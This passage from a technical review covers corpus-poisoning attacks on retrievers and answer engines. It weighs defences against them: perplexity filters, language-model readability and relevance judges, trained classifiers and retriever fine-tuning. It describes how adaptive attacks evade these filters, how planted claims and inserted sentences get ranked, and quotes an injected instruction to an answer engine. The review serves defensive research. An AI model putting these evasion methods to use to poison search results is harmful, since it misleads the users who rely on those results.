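Only classifiers that did not use the query improved the results. One of these, RoBERTa, raised the score to 0.384. A version that also received the query classified single documents more accurately (99.4% compared with 98.0%) but reduced the score to 0.345. Altered documents are meant to look relevant to the query, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the classifier had partly learned to treat relevance itself as a sign of an attack.

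### Optimising for fluency

The next attacks confirmed the warning from 2023. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter against their own attack on E5, a popular retriever, using ten injected passages per concept. The filter worked well against the original attack, but they then made three adaptive versions that kept most of their success after filtering. One included GPT-2's perplexity in the optimisation, another limited the optimised part of the passage to ten tokens, and the third considered only tokens that GPT-2 rated as likely.

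How far this result applies to perplexity filters in general depends on the threshold, which was the highest perplexity of any benign passage. A single odd passage could therefore set the threshold, and a corpus of millions can contain very strange passages. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 legitimate passages have a perplexity below 200 and the last one, a garbled table, has 5,000. The threshold is then 5,000, so an injected passage with a perplexity of 900 gets through, although its perplexity is higher than that of 99.9% of the legitimate passages.

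Such a lenient filter is therefore relatively easy for an adaptive attack to pass, and an operator who accepted some false alarms might catch more of the attack's passages. But a stricter threshold may not help much, because when Ben-Tov and Sharif plotted the perplexities, the adaptive passages were mixed in with the benign ones instead of clustered just under the limit. The lenient threshold also makes the result for the original attack more striking, because those passages stood out from even the oddest legitimate text.

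Li and Lupart used a different method to achieve lower perplexities. They trained a model to reconstruct a text from its token embeddings, changed the embeddings of a real document, and used the model to convert the changed embeddings back into text. The model predicts each token from the context of the whole document, which probably explains why its output has lower perplexity. Average perplexities ranged from 159 to 522, compared with at least 6,000 for HotFlip on the same test sets.

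The documents had low perplexity but were still nonsense to a human reader. On all six test sets, they reached the top ten, where ranking matters most, for fewer queries than the HotFlip documents did (49% compared with 77% on Natural Questions, for example). They reached the top 50 for more queries than the HotFlip documents on four of the six sets. A filter that forces an attacker to switch methods can therefore reduce the harm even if it never catches the new documents.

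Li and Lupart compared the perplexities of HotFlip documents and the new documents with those of genuine top results for Quora, a collection of questions averaging 11 words. A perplexity filter could easily distinguish the HotFlip documents from the genuine results, but the new documents were hard to detect. Short texts may be harder to judge in general, because the language model has little context to predict from and one rare name can dominate the average.

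### Planted claims in plain prose

An attacker can also avoid gibberish by having a language model write the document. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to make answer engines evasive. Each injected document opens with the target query, continues with a passage on the same subject and then suggests that the sources conflict or the matter is uncertain. This leads the answer engine to give a fluent but inconclusive reply. With Contriever as the retriever, 97.8% of the injected documents for Natural Questions appeared in the top five results for their target query.

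The researchers measured the perplexity filter by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen injected document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen benign one. For example, if two injected documents have perplexities of 35 and 60, and two benign ones have 30 and 50, the injected document scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it avoids the problem with the lenient limit above.

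On Natural Questions, the filter's AUC was 0.548, barely better than guessing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, it was 0.760, but Zhang and colleagues report that practical thresholds still flagged many benign passages. An AUC covers all thresholds equally, including ones that would discard half the corpus, so a filter can have a fairly high AUC and still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates an operator needs.

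On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the AUC was only 0.197. In about four out of five pairs, the injected document was more predictable than the benign one, presumably because a language model writes more regular prose than many people do. Reversing the filter to discard text that is too predictable would have worked fairly well on FiQA, but it would have failed on HotpotQA, and it would penalise well-edited writing and legitimate text that people produce with AI.

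These figures come from about 100 queries per collection, and the benign documents used for comparison were ones the retriever had returned. The comparison is therefore realistic for a filter at the end of the search pipeline, but less so for one that examines the entire corpus.

Attackers can evade a perplexity filter without writing much. In the preprint *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma made injected documents by combining a query's wording with a planted claim. The documents had a median perplexity of 33 under GPT-2, compared with 41 for benign text. A filter set to a 1% false-positive rate flagged none of them, but it flagged every passage the researchers had optimised with HotFlip, and those passages had a median perplexity of about 32,000.

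This threshold was much stricter than a limit set by the strangest benign passage, so the filter did not fail because it was too lenient. The planted claim gave the correct answer as the invented code "ZQX-77341". GPT-2 could hardly have predicted that code, but the ordinary words around it apparently kept the passage's average perplexity low. In a test with a complete answer engine, the planted claim appeared in the answers for 88% of the target queries.

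### What the filter still removes

The filter still works against the crudest attacks and takes little compute. With perplexity measured by GPT-2, the threshold of 472 kept 99.9% of the original documents in the ranking test by Chen and colleagues, while the HotFlip passages made by Pathak and Sharma had a median perplexity almost 70 times that threshold. As a rough estimate, a threshold of about 472 should therefore remove most gibberish of this kind and flag around one legitimate document in a thousand. Across the whole MS MARCO corpus, that would still mean nearly 9,000 false flags, so demoting the flagged passages or passing them to another check would be safer than deleting them.

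Removing gibberish has some value because plain prose cannot do everything that optimised text can. When Chang and colleagues injected malicious text without a trigger, no natural query retrieved it in any of their 11 collections, and they describe the gains from copying the query into the text as modest. The plain documents in the two 2026 studies were retrieved far more reliably, but each was written for one query and stayed close to its subject. Attackers need optimisation more when their payload has nothing to do with the query, or when they want one passage to appear for many different questions, and the filter limits them to triggers that are short or fluent.

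Perplexity filters can wrongly flag unusual but legitimate text. Parts lists, tables, computer code, old spellings and scanned pages with recognition errors can all have high perplexity, as can text in a language that was rare in the model's training data. An average false-positive rate doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one type of document. For example, a company's index might hold 100,000 documents, including 3,000 parts lists, and the filter might flag 1% of the total. If all 1,000 flagged documents are parts lists, a third of the lists disappear from search, and an engineer who looks up a part number may find nothing. The company could set a separate threshold for each type of document, but an attacker could then disguise an injected passage as a parts list.

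## The argument for checking whether retrieved text is readable

A perplexity filter measures how predictable each word is from the words before it. A text can score well on this measure and still make no sense, so researchers have proposed also checking readability, by having a person or a language model judge whether the text makes sense as a whole.

### Predictable text without meaning

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, made texts that pass the first test and fail the second. They used a language model to propose likely next words and kept those that brought the text's embedding closer to queries about a chosen subject. One text about the Xbox includes the words "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". No single word is very surprising, partly because a name that has just appeared several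 times is likely to appear again. Unlike HotFlip texts, these texts had perplexities within the range of real MS MARCO documents.

Traditional readability formulas are not enough to detect unreadable text. The Dale-Chall formula, for instance, scores a text's difficulty by its sentence length and its share of words missing from a list of familiar ones. It ignores word order, so "The cat sat on the mat" and "Mat the on sat cat the" get the same score. The formula does react to the broken words in HotFlip documents. In *VerTox* (2026), a study of attacks on ranking models, these documents scored 7.0 points higher (harder to read) on average than benign ones. Documents written by a language model scored much closer to benign ones.

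Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model whether each text was meaningless, whether it was unintelligible and whether it was gibberish. Each "No" earned the text one point, so scores ran from 0 to 6. The low-perplexity texts on ten chosen subjects all scored 0, and practically no legitimate document did. The method worked less well on 500 texts aimed at queries in general. Flagging only scores of 0 caught 49% of them, while flagging scores of 2 or less caught 74% but also flagged 2% of the legitimate documents.

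### The argument in three premises

The following is a reconstruction of the case for a readability check, not a quotation from any one paper:

1. Text optimised for similarity to queries is often unusable by a reader.
2. A search engine loses nothing by withholding text that nobody can use.
3. A judge can recognise such text with few errors.

Therefore, a search engine should check whether retrieved text is readable and withhold it if it is not.

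This argument doesn't require the operator to show that an attacker planted the text. A legitimate page that a faulty crawler has garbled is just as useless to a reader, and the same check can remove it. The operator also needs no examples of past attacks, unlike someone who trains a classifier.

The word "often" in the first premise limits the conclusion, because the check can't stop optimised text that is readable. A reader could also accept the second premise and still reject the check if the judge withholds many usable documents.

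### How often optimised text is unusable

The first premise is true of attacks that ignore readability. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025) gives the example of a document about lending money and collecting interest. The paper's method produced a counterpart that has a similar embedding but contains "you. to to to money to taxes. taxes tax." and would teach a reader nothing about loans.

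*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested the premise on human readers. Its attack, also called SilentRetrieval, is designed to keep its documents fluent. It starts from a real passage on the subject of the query, changes some of the words under a limit on perplexity, and adds a sentence with a false answer. Qian compared it with the attack by Zhong and colleagues and with PoisonedRAG, which aims each document at a single query to change the answer.

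Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 from each attack and 150 benign, in random order. They scored each document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness. Qian combined the annotators' ratings for each document and counted it as flagged if its suspiciousness was 4 or more.

| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
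|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4.52 | 4.41 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| Attack by Zhong and colleagues | 1.87 | 2.14 | 4.24 | 83.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 1.94 | 14.7% |

The percentages for SilentRetrieval and the benign documents correspond to 22 and 11 documents out of 150. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.064). Qian therefore does not claim that the attack's documents are indistinguishable from benign ones, and a larger study might well confirm a difference.

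Even if the difference is real, it would have little practical use. Suppose one of ten search results comes from SilentRetrieval and the other nine are benign. At these rates, the annotators would flag 0.147 injected documents and 9 × 0.073 = 0.66 benign ones per query on average, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. The annotators were also looking for suspicious documents, so they were probably more alert than someone who only wants an answer.

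A smaller test by Qian gave similar results. Three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia judged whether passages would survive a first review by other editors. They expected 78% of SilentRetrieval's 50 passages to survive, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the attack by Zhong and colleagues. The test included no genuine passages, so it doesn't show how many of those the volunteers would have rejected.

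The figures for the older attacks come from Qian's own versions of them. This matters most for PoisonedRAG. Its documents had an average perplexity of 412.6 in Qian's main experiment on Natural Questions, but Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov list it among the methods that produce low-perplexity text. Other versions of PoisonedRAG might therefore look less suspicious than the 56.7% suggests.

The first premise applies to attackers who optimise only for similarity. It is much weaker for attackers who start from a real passage or also optimise for readability, and a readability check gives attackers a reason to do so.

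### What a search engine could lose

Withholding a text that nobody can use does no harm. But a search engine has to rely on its judge to rate which documents are unreadable, and some of the documents it withholds may be useful.

In Zhang and colleagues' test with six answers per text, 16% of legitimate MS MARCO documents received at least one "Yes" to the question of whether they were meaningless, unintelligible or gibberish. An operator who discarded every such document would remove an average of 1.6 of every ten legitimate results. A cutoff that flags 3% of documents would remove an average of 0.3 results per query, and about one query in four would lose at least one. These figures assume that retrieved documents are as likely to be flagged as others and that the errors are independent.

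These rates are averages for a collection of mostly English prose from web pages. A company's files or a multilingual index may contain far more documents of the following kinds, which a judge might reject.

| Document | What may look unreadable | Who could still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Numbers without their column headings, once software has converted the page to plain text | Someone looking up one value |
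| Product list | Names, sizes and codes without sentences | A buyer who knows the product code |
| Computer code or error log | Symbols, abbreviations and repeated lines | A programmer who searches for the same error message |
| Scanned text | Recognition errors, such as "tbe" for "the" | A historian or a lawyer looking for an old record |
| Text in dialect | Spelling and grammar that differ from the standard language | People who speak or study the dialect |
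| Text in another language | Words that the judge rarely saw in training | Anyone who reads that language |

In some of these cases, the judge may be able to interpret the document but still give it a low score because the operator has asked the wrong question. A list of screws, for example, could easily get a low score if the question is "Is this text readable?" The operator could instead ask whether the text makes sense as prose, a table, a list or code. This might reduce the false flags, but, as with separate perplexity thresholds, an attacker could then disguise optimised words as a list.

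A better question doesn't help if the judge model handles a document's language poorly, because it can't reliably distinguish a sensible paragraph from shuffled words. The operator could use a judge that works better in that language or leave those documents out of the check. Otherwise, false flags may mainly affect people who read it. The same problem could arise with dialects, even when the judge handles the standard language well.

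Another difficulty is that answer engines split documents into passages, which may begin mid-sentence or refer to "the second method" without naming it. When Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov studied how people rate readability, they told volunteers to ignore whether a text was complete. Their filter's prompt to GPT-4o doesn't include this instruction, so the filter may penalise passages for being incomplete.

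In an answer engine, a language model also reads the retrieved text. It may find the right number in a table that has lost its layout, even if a person can't use the table, so withholding the table could make the answer worse. The second premise therefore holds for answer engines only if neither the user nor the language model can use the text.

A document's usefulness also depends on the query. A price list may be the best result for "28-inch inner tube price" but is a poor one for "history of the bicycle". A check after retrieval can use the query, although an injected document is designed to look relevant. When Chen and colleagues gave their classifier the query, the search results got worse.

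Broader checks may flag more legitimate documents. To assess how well an attack hides its documents, *MIRAGE* (2025) prompted a language model to rank documents by how likely they were to be poisoned. The prompt lists garbled text and contradictions as signs of poisoning, but also repeated patterns and overly formal sentences, and it describes normal documents as having "professional formatting". Error logs have repeated patterns, contracts are very formal, and few forum posts have professional formatting. Because a ranking always puts some document first, an operator who removed the most suspicious of ten results would remove a legitimate one whenever none had been injected.

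Before using a readability check, an operator can test it separately on each important type of document. If the check flags none of 300 randomly chosen code files, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true false-positive rate for code is below 1%. The same result with 30 files would only rule out rates above roughly 10%. Demoting flagged documents is safer than removing them, and an answer engine can still link to those it keeps out of the answer.

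### How well GPT-4o recognises unreadable text

Zhang and colleagues later revised their study under the title *Adversarial Decoding*. They replaced the six yes-or-no answers with a single GPT-4o score of a text's readability, from 0 to 5. They tested this check on two kinds of injected text for answer engines.

The first came from BEAST, which builds a text from likely next words but doesn't check whether the whole text makes sense. The second came from the paper's own method, also called adversarial decoding. It works similarly but adds a readability score, based on how much higher a small Llama model scores "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the text is readable. This makes it an adaptive attack on readability checks.

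In a March 2025 preprint, researchers set each filter's threshold to catch 80% of the injected texts, then counted how many legitimate MS MARCO documents it wrongly flagged. For example, if 8 of 10 injected texts score 3 or less, the filter must reject every document scoring 3 or less. If 5 of 50 legitimate documents also score that low, the false-positive rate is 10%. Attacks that are hard to distinguish from normal text raise the threshold and produce more false flags.

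The peer-reviewed version (2026) instead set the thresholds using legitimate documents and measured how many injected texts each filter caught. The readability check rejected texts that scored below 2, a threshold that 3% of MS MARCO documents fell below. The perplexity filter's threshold rejected the most surprising 1% of legitimate documents. In the table, low figures are good for the defender in the first two rows, and high figures are good in the last two.

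| Measurement | BEAST | Text optimised to be readable |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint: false positives of the readability check | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Preprint: false positives of the perplexity filter | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Published version: injected texts caught by the readability check | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Published version: injected texts caught by the perplexity filter | 40.0% | 13.3% |

The readability check was clearly better against BEAST. BEAST's output for the Xbox contained phrases such as "Here comes Xbox Xbox on Xbox One", which a perplexity filter can miss but GPT-4o apparently flags as nonsense. Against the adaptive text, the perplexity filter did better in both versions. An operator using the readability check to catch 80% of that text would have had to discard nearly two thirds of the legitimate documents.

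The preprint may have tested very few legitimate texts, since its three non-zero rates are all whole thirtieths (4, 5 and 19 out of 30). If the sample contained 30 documents, a filter that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate texts on average would still have about a 4% chance of flagging none of them. The 0.0% therefore doesn't show that the check has no false positives, and the 3% in the published version is probably a better estimate of the false-positive rate.

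Another source of error is that GPT-4o may score texts lower than people do. Zhang and colleagues generated texts at seven levels of readability, as measured by their Llama model, and asked GPT-4o and three student volunteers to score them. Both gave higher scores to texts that were more readable by Llama's measure, but GPT-4o's scores were much lower. Its average was 1.70 at the middle level and 3.55 at the highest, compared with 3.32 and 4.22 for the volunteers.

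GPT-4o's agreement with people on the order of the texts supports the third premise, because a judge that ranks texts as people do can be useful with a suitable cutoff. But their scores differ in level, so an operator can't choose the cutoff from the scale's wording. At a cutoff of 2, GPT-4o would reject many middle-level texts that people found moderately readable. This gap may differ for ordinary documents, since the texts in the comparison were generated.

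Li, Lupart and colleagues had language models and three experts answer two questions about injected documents, using 30 documents from each attack. The models were stricter than the experts on the first question, where they tended to answer "No" when uncertain. They were more permissive on the second, especially when a document kept repeating the same keywords, which they often mistook for similarity in meaning. Repetition is common in optimised text, so this error could help an attacker.

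### Using both filters

An operator could reject any document flagged by either the perplexity filter or the readability check. At the cutoffs in the published version of *Adversarial Decoding*, this would wrongly reject between 3% and 4% of legitimate MS MARCO documents, depending on how far the two sets of false flags overlap. It would catch at least 81.8% of the BEAST texts, compared with 40.0% for perplexity alone. It would catch 13.3% of the adaptive texts, the same as perplexity alone, because the readability check catches none of them.

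If the operator rejected only documents that both filters flag, it would lose at most 1% of legitimate documents. But it would catch no more than 40.0% of the BEAST texts and none of the adaptive ones, because an attacker would need to pass only one filter.

The perplexity filter did better against the adaptive text, but that doesn't make it the stronger defence in general, because each filter probably looks best against attacks designed mainly to pass the other. Adversarial decoding optimises directly for readability and controls perplexity only indirectly, by choosing among words to which a language model assigns high probability. Attackers who expect a perplexity filter can also optimise for low perplexity, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did.

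Dropping the readability check because of the 0.0% result would let BEAST's simpler texts back in, and dropping the perplexity filter would make the adaptive attack easier. Keeping both therefore makes sense if the operator can tolerate the false flags. The operator can run the perplexity filter on the whole corpus with a lenient threshold and the readability check on the few documents that reach the results.

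A readability check may make an attack less successful even if the attacker evades it, since some of the most effective texts are unreadable. In their first study, Zhang and colleagues aimed texts at queries containing a chosen word, such as "spotify". Low-perplexity texts reached the top ten for 73% of these queries, compared with 64% for texts that also had to appear natural. For texts aimed at queries in general, the rate was 25% without the naturalness requirement and 8% with it, though part of that drop may come from a narrower search for the natural texts.

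The reduction also depends on the retriever. In the published version, BEAST's texts reached Contriever's top ten for 67.0% of queries, compared with 60.8% for the readable texts. With a newer retriever based on the Qwen2 language model, the rate was 41.0% for both, so making the text readable did not reduce the attack's success.

### Whether attackers can manipulate the judge

The adaptive texts show that an attacker doesn't need access to the operator's judge. In the first study, the researchers optimised their texts for one question and one Llama model, but the texts also did well with the two other questions and with GPT-4o. Catching 70% of the texts on ten chosen subjects meant discarding 16% of the legitimate documents. Keeping the question secret or asking several similar ones may therefore add little protection, because if one language model rates a text as readable, another will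 often rate it as readable too.

Many of the attacker's texts really are readable, so the judge labels them correctly. One begins with a statement that the Xbox is awful and an instruction to the answer engine to say "I hate Xbox" before every answer. The sentence is easy to understand, so it should pass a readability check. To catch it, the operator would need a different kind of check, for whether the content belongs in the document.

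An attacker could also, in principle, manipulate the judge directly by including instructions to it in the text it processes. An operator can reduce this risk by clearly marking where the document begins and ends and by accepting only a number as output. These measures don't guarantee that the judge ignores the instructions, which could still affect the number it gives.

There is evidence that attackers can mislead language models that judge relevance, a task related to judging readability. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) describes an attempt to protect GPT-4o from passages with inserted content by instructing it in the prompt to give no points for harmful content unrelated to the query and to withhold the top score from passages with random content. The attacks succeeded less often but still fairly frequently, and GPT-4o's scores moved further from those of human assessors. With a stricter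 prompt, a readability judge could likewise miss fewer attacks but make more mistakes on ordinary documents.

### The cost of checking and the effect of newer judges

A readability check requires a language model to process every passage being checked. If a passage has 100 tokens and the question adds 20, checking ten results takes about 1,200 tokens of input per query. The system can check the passages in parallel, so the user waits for roughly one judgement instead of ten. The original method asks each of two models three questions, so it would need six judgements per passage.

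Readability doesn't depend on the query, so an operator can store a passage's score and reuse it across queries, which isn't possible with a check that also considers the query. Checking all 8.84 million passages in MS MARCO once would require as many judgements as checking ten fresh results for each of 884,000 queries. A busy search engine would handle that many queries quickly, so scoring the corpus in advance could take less computation. For an index of hundreds of billions of pages, scoring each passage when it first appears in the results would be more practical. The engine would have to repeat the check whenever the page changes, or an attacker could wait for a harmless version to pass and then replace it.

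The models used as judges in these experiments are old, so the results don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would perform. For the 2026 version of *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3-8B in their perplexity filter but kept GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, as the readability judge. In Qian's study, a filter based on the even older GPT-4 caught 14.2% of the SilentRetrieval documents, about the same share as the human annotators flagged.

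A stronger judge would probably make fewer mistakes with code, damaged scans and less common languages. It might also detect small breaks in meaning that GPT-4o missed. But attackers can also use stronger models to write their texts and test them before publication. And if an injected document makes sense to a reader, a more accurate readability judge will be more likely to let it through.

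## Readable documents with unrelated or harmful insertions

A readable document can still be a bad search result. It may be off topic, fail to answer the question, or answer it wrongly. It may also answer the question well but contain one sentence that an attacker added.

### What usability adds to readability

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Each passage in the table passes one more test than the one above it.

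| Passage | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens at nine every day except Monday." | Readable | Relevant |
| "The yolk of an egg sets as it cooks, so timing matters." | Readable, relevant | Useful |
| "For a soft yolk, boil the egg for 20 minutes." | Readable, relevant, useful | True |

A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the query, and useful if it would give the user what they need, assuming it is correct. To find out that 20 minutes is wrong, a search engine would have to compare the passage with other documents.

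An attacker could take a passage that passes all four tests ("For a soft yolk, boil the egg for six minutes") and add the sentence "The staff at Harbour Clinic are all thieves". The passage would still be readable and tell the user how long to boil an egg. A judge that checks only whether the passage answers the query can correctly find that it does and let the insult through.

### Two ways to insert text

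In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin tested two manipulations that require no optimisation and no access to the search model's parameters. One adds an arbitrary sentence to a relevant passage, as in the egg example. The other, a form of keyword stuffing, adds the query or its main words to an arbitrary passage. They tried the second with both real passages and random words.

They tested five retrievers, four rerankers and two language-model relevance judges, mostly on MS MARCO passages. A relevance judge scores how relevant a passage is to a query. Researchers use these judges in place of human assessors, and a search engine operator could also use one to filter results. The two judges tested were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B. Both scored passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer).

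The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the researchers added random sentences to a passage that the model already rated highest for the query. An attack succeeded if a retriever or reranker placed the altered passage in the top five, or if a judge gave it a score of 3.

| Model | One sentence, start | One sentence, middle | One sentence, end | Two sentences, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
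| BGE-base (retriever) | 34.2 | 48.9 | 59.6 | 16.1 |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 56.3 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| MonoT5-base (reranker) | 57.3 | 84.7 | 96.9 | 34.8 |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 42.1 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 53.2 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 22.6 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 13.2 |

The retrievers and rerankers were generally easiest to mislead when the inserted sentence came at the end. The average MS MARCO passage has 3.5 sentences, so one inserted sentence makes up about 22% of the resulting text and two make up about 36%. Inserting two sentences instead of one roughly halved BGE-base's top-five rate. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave a perfect score most often when the unrelated sentence came first, and it did so no less often when there were two. Tamber and Lin could not explain this.

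Some of these successes are weak evidence of a fault, because a passage that keeps all its relevant sentences and gains one irrelevant one may still be among the five best in the corpus. Ranking first is stronger evidence, because the altered passage then outranks every clean one. The highest rate of this among retrievers was 23.1% of cases, for a version of E5 with the irrelevant sentence added at the end of the passage.

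The judges' scores need to be interpreted with similar care. GPT-4o gave at least 2 points to more than 90% of the altered passages in every position, but the scale allows a 2 when the answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information". A score of 3 is harder to justify, since it requires a passage dedicated to the query, and a passage with a random sentence in it is not.

### Query words in unrelated passages

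Adding query words produced almost the opposite pattern. When the researchers put the query once at the start of a random passage, retrievers ranked the passage first in at most 6.8% of cases. With three copies of the query, the rate was 12.0% to 20.4%, and with random words instead of a real passage, it was 22.7% to 47.8%. GPT-4o was rarely misled, giving a perfect score to at most 0.2% of these passages in any arrangement.

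A judge like GPT-4o could therefore remove much of what a retriever lets through when an attacker inserts query words into an unrelated text. It offers less protection when the original text is at least partly relevant. Among passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, adding the query at the start raised the score to 3 in 46.0% of cases.

The results also depend on the kind of query. BGE-large gave the top rank to random words preceded by the query for 2.8% of queries in one of the MS MARCO test sets, but for 85.6% in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, and 91.7% in Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate. Tamber and Lin suggest the difference may arise because the queries in SciFact and Climate-FEVER are statements rather than questions. A passage that repeats a claim looks like a passage about that claim, but one that repeats a question doesn't look like an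 answer.

### Larger models and passages written to order

Larger models were generally no more robust. BGE-large was easier to mislead with an inserted sentence than BGE-base, wherever the sentence was placed, and GPT-4o gave perfect scores to altered passages more often than Llama did. MonoT5-large resisted inserted sentences better than MonoT5-base, but it was more easily misled by a query placed in front of random words. Only two pairs of models differ mainly in size, which is little evidence for a general rule. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse.

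An attacker can also write a new passage instead of copying an existing one. GPT-4o wrote relevant passages of about 200 words, and the researchers put an unrelated sentence at the start of each. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave all of them a perfect score. BGE-large ranked such passages first in 34.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% for altered passages from the corpus. One reason may be that an altered copy has to outrank its clean original.

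The models also did little to penalise hateful sentences, which came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. Among sentences of similar length, 79.4% of hateful ones reached BGE-large's top five, compared with 70.1% of random ones. GPT-4o gave perfect scores to 41.4% of passages with a hateful sentence and 63.1% of those with a random one. This gap is partly due to the content filter of the service that ran GPT-4o, because the researchers recorded a 0 whenever the filter blocked a request, according to the first version of *Illusions of Relevance*.

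### Filtering with a trained classifier

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on clean and altered MS MARCO passages. Both training sets included the same kinds of query and keyword insertions, but one also had random sentences inserted in relevant passages, while the other had hateful sentences inserted in them.

The classifier trained on random sentences was very accurate on familiar material. On one MS MARCO test set, it missed 0.8% of passages with random sentences and 0.9% of those with hateful ones. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of the passages in the corpus, which would be more than 100,000 legitimate passages. The study did not measure how the filter would change the ranking of ordinary results.

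On TREC-COVID, a collection of research articles about COVID-19, the same classifier missed 8.9% of passages with random sentences inserted and 12.7% of those with hateful ones. On FiQA, a collection of financial forum posts, it caught nearly all passages with insertions, but its false-positive rate rose to 3.2%.

The classifier trained on hateful sentences missed 26.3% of passages with random sentences on the first MS MARCO test set and wrongly flagged 12.6% of FiQA, even though its narrower target might seem to make the task easier. FiQA's forum posts contain informal language and swearing, which the classifier may have mistaken for inserted abuse.

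Some false positives are hard to avoid because legitimate passages can also contain unrelated sentences. Tamber and Lin found such passages in the collections and suspected that the unrelated sentences came from software extracting text from complicated web pages. An advertisement or a newsletter invitation in the middle of an article can look just like an attacker's insertion.

These tests also used the same simple insertions as the training. Chen and colleagues had already found that classifiers trained on one ranking attack were nearly useless against others, so the low miss rates may not hold when an attacker works the message into the surrounding text.

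### Training the retriever to discount insertions

Another defence changes the retriever so that it scores altered passages lower, which avoids a separate decision about which passages to delete. Only the January 2025 version of *Illusions of Relevance* reports an experiment with this defence, in which the researchers fine-tuned BGE-base on MS MARCO.

Ordinary training of this kind shows the retriever a query q and a relevant passage p, together with passages for other queries. It rewards the retriever for making p more similar to q than the others are. The defence adds altered passages to those that p has to beat. For one query, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

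loss = −log( e^(s(q,p)/τ) / (P + M) )

Here s(q,p) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of q and p. P is the sum of e^(s/τ) over all the ordinary passages, including p, and M is the sum of e^(s/τ′) over the altered ones. The loss is low only if p accounts for most of the total, so training pushes the altered passages away from the query.

The settings τ and τ′ control how strongly similarity counts, and a tiny increase in τ′ can make the defence much milder. With a similarity of 0.80 and τ′ at 0.01, an altered passage contributes e^80 to the total. Raising τ′ to 0.011 reduces this by a factor of roughly 1,400, to about e^72.7.

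The table gives the results for the stricter setting, where the training insertions were random sentences. NDCG@10 scores the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. The column for ordinary fine-tuning shows the effect of the extra training without altered passages.

| Collection | Insertions in top five, before and after | NDCG@10, original | NDCG@10, ordinary fine-tuning | NDCG@10, defence |
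|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (2019 queries) | 36.5% / 2.4% | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| FiQA | 66.7% / 3.6% | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.258 |
| SciFact | 94.8% / 15.1% | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.638 |
| Climate-FEVER | 79.1% / 4.1% | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| TREC-COVID | 28.1% / 3.3% | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.696 |

On MS MARCO, the defence does not appear to reduce search quality. The protection carried over to the other collections, but ordinary search quality did not. On FiQA, NDCG@10 was 35% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who tested the defence only on text like the training data would have missed this drop, and users would get worse results even if nobody attacked the corpus.

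With τ′ at 0.011, quality recovered to 0.308 on FiQA and 0.691 on SciFact, but the share of insertions in the top five rose to 8.9% on FiQA and 24.2% on SciFact. Training against hateful sentences instead of random ones also preserved more quality on the unfamiliar collections, particularly SciFact (0.713). The retriever may have learned to discount a certain kind of content rather than every digression, in which case it would give less protection against a harmless-looking advertisement.

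### Asking the judge to be cautious

Of the three defences, the stricter GPT-4o prompt mentioned earlier needs the fewest resources. Under this prompt, harmful, irrelevant content should score 0 and random content should not score 3. When Tamber and Lin tested it on the 2019 MS MARCO queries, the share of passages with random sentences that received a perfect score fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. The share scoring 2 or more fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%, though the new instructions still allow a 2 for random content.

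The improvement was larger for passages with hateful sentences, which GPT-4o was instructed to score 0. The share it rated highly relevant (a score of 2 or more) fell from 76.9% to 16.9%.

At the same time, GPT-4o's average error compared with human assessors rose from 0.563 to 0.637 points for the 2019 queries and from 0.461 to 0.564 for the 2020 queries. The study doesn't show which passages caused the extra disagreement. If GPT-4o mainly lowered the scores of web pages with stray text, the increase might be acceptable, but if it lowered the scores of good answers with a short digression, users would lose useful results. The researchers tested the cautious prompt only on MS MARCO queries, so its effect on forum posts or scientific abstracts is unknown.

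### Fluent sentences made for ranking

Anyone who reads the whole passage can easily spot random sentences. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026) studies insertions that fit in better. Its attack, CRAFT, uses a language model trained to write a sentence that raises a document's rank for a given query. The document already contains what the attacker wants people to see, and the rest of its text stays unchanged.

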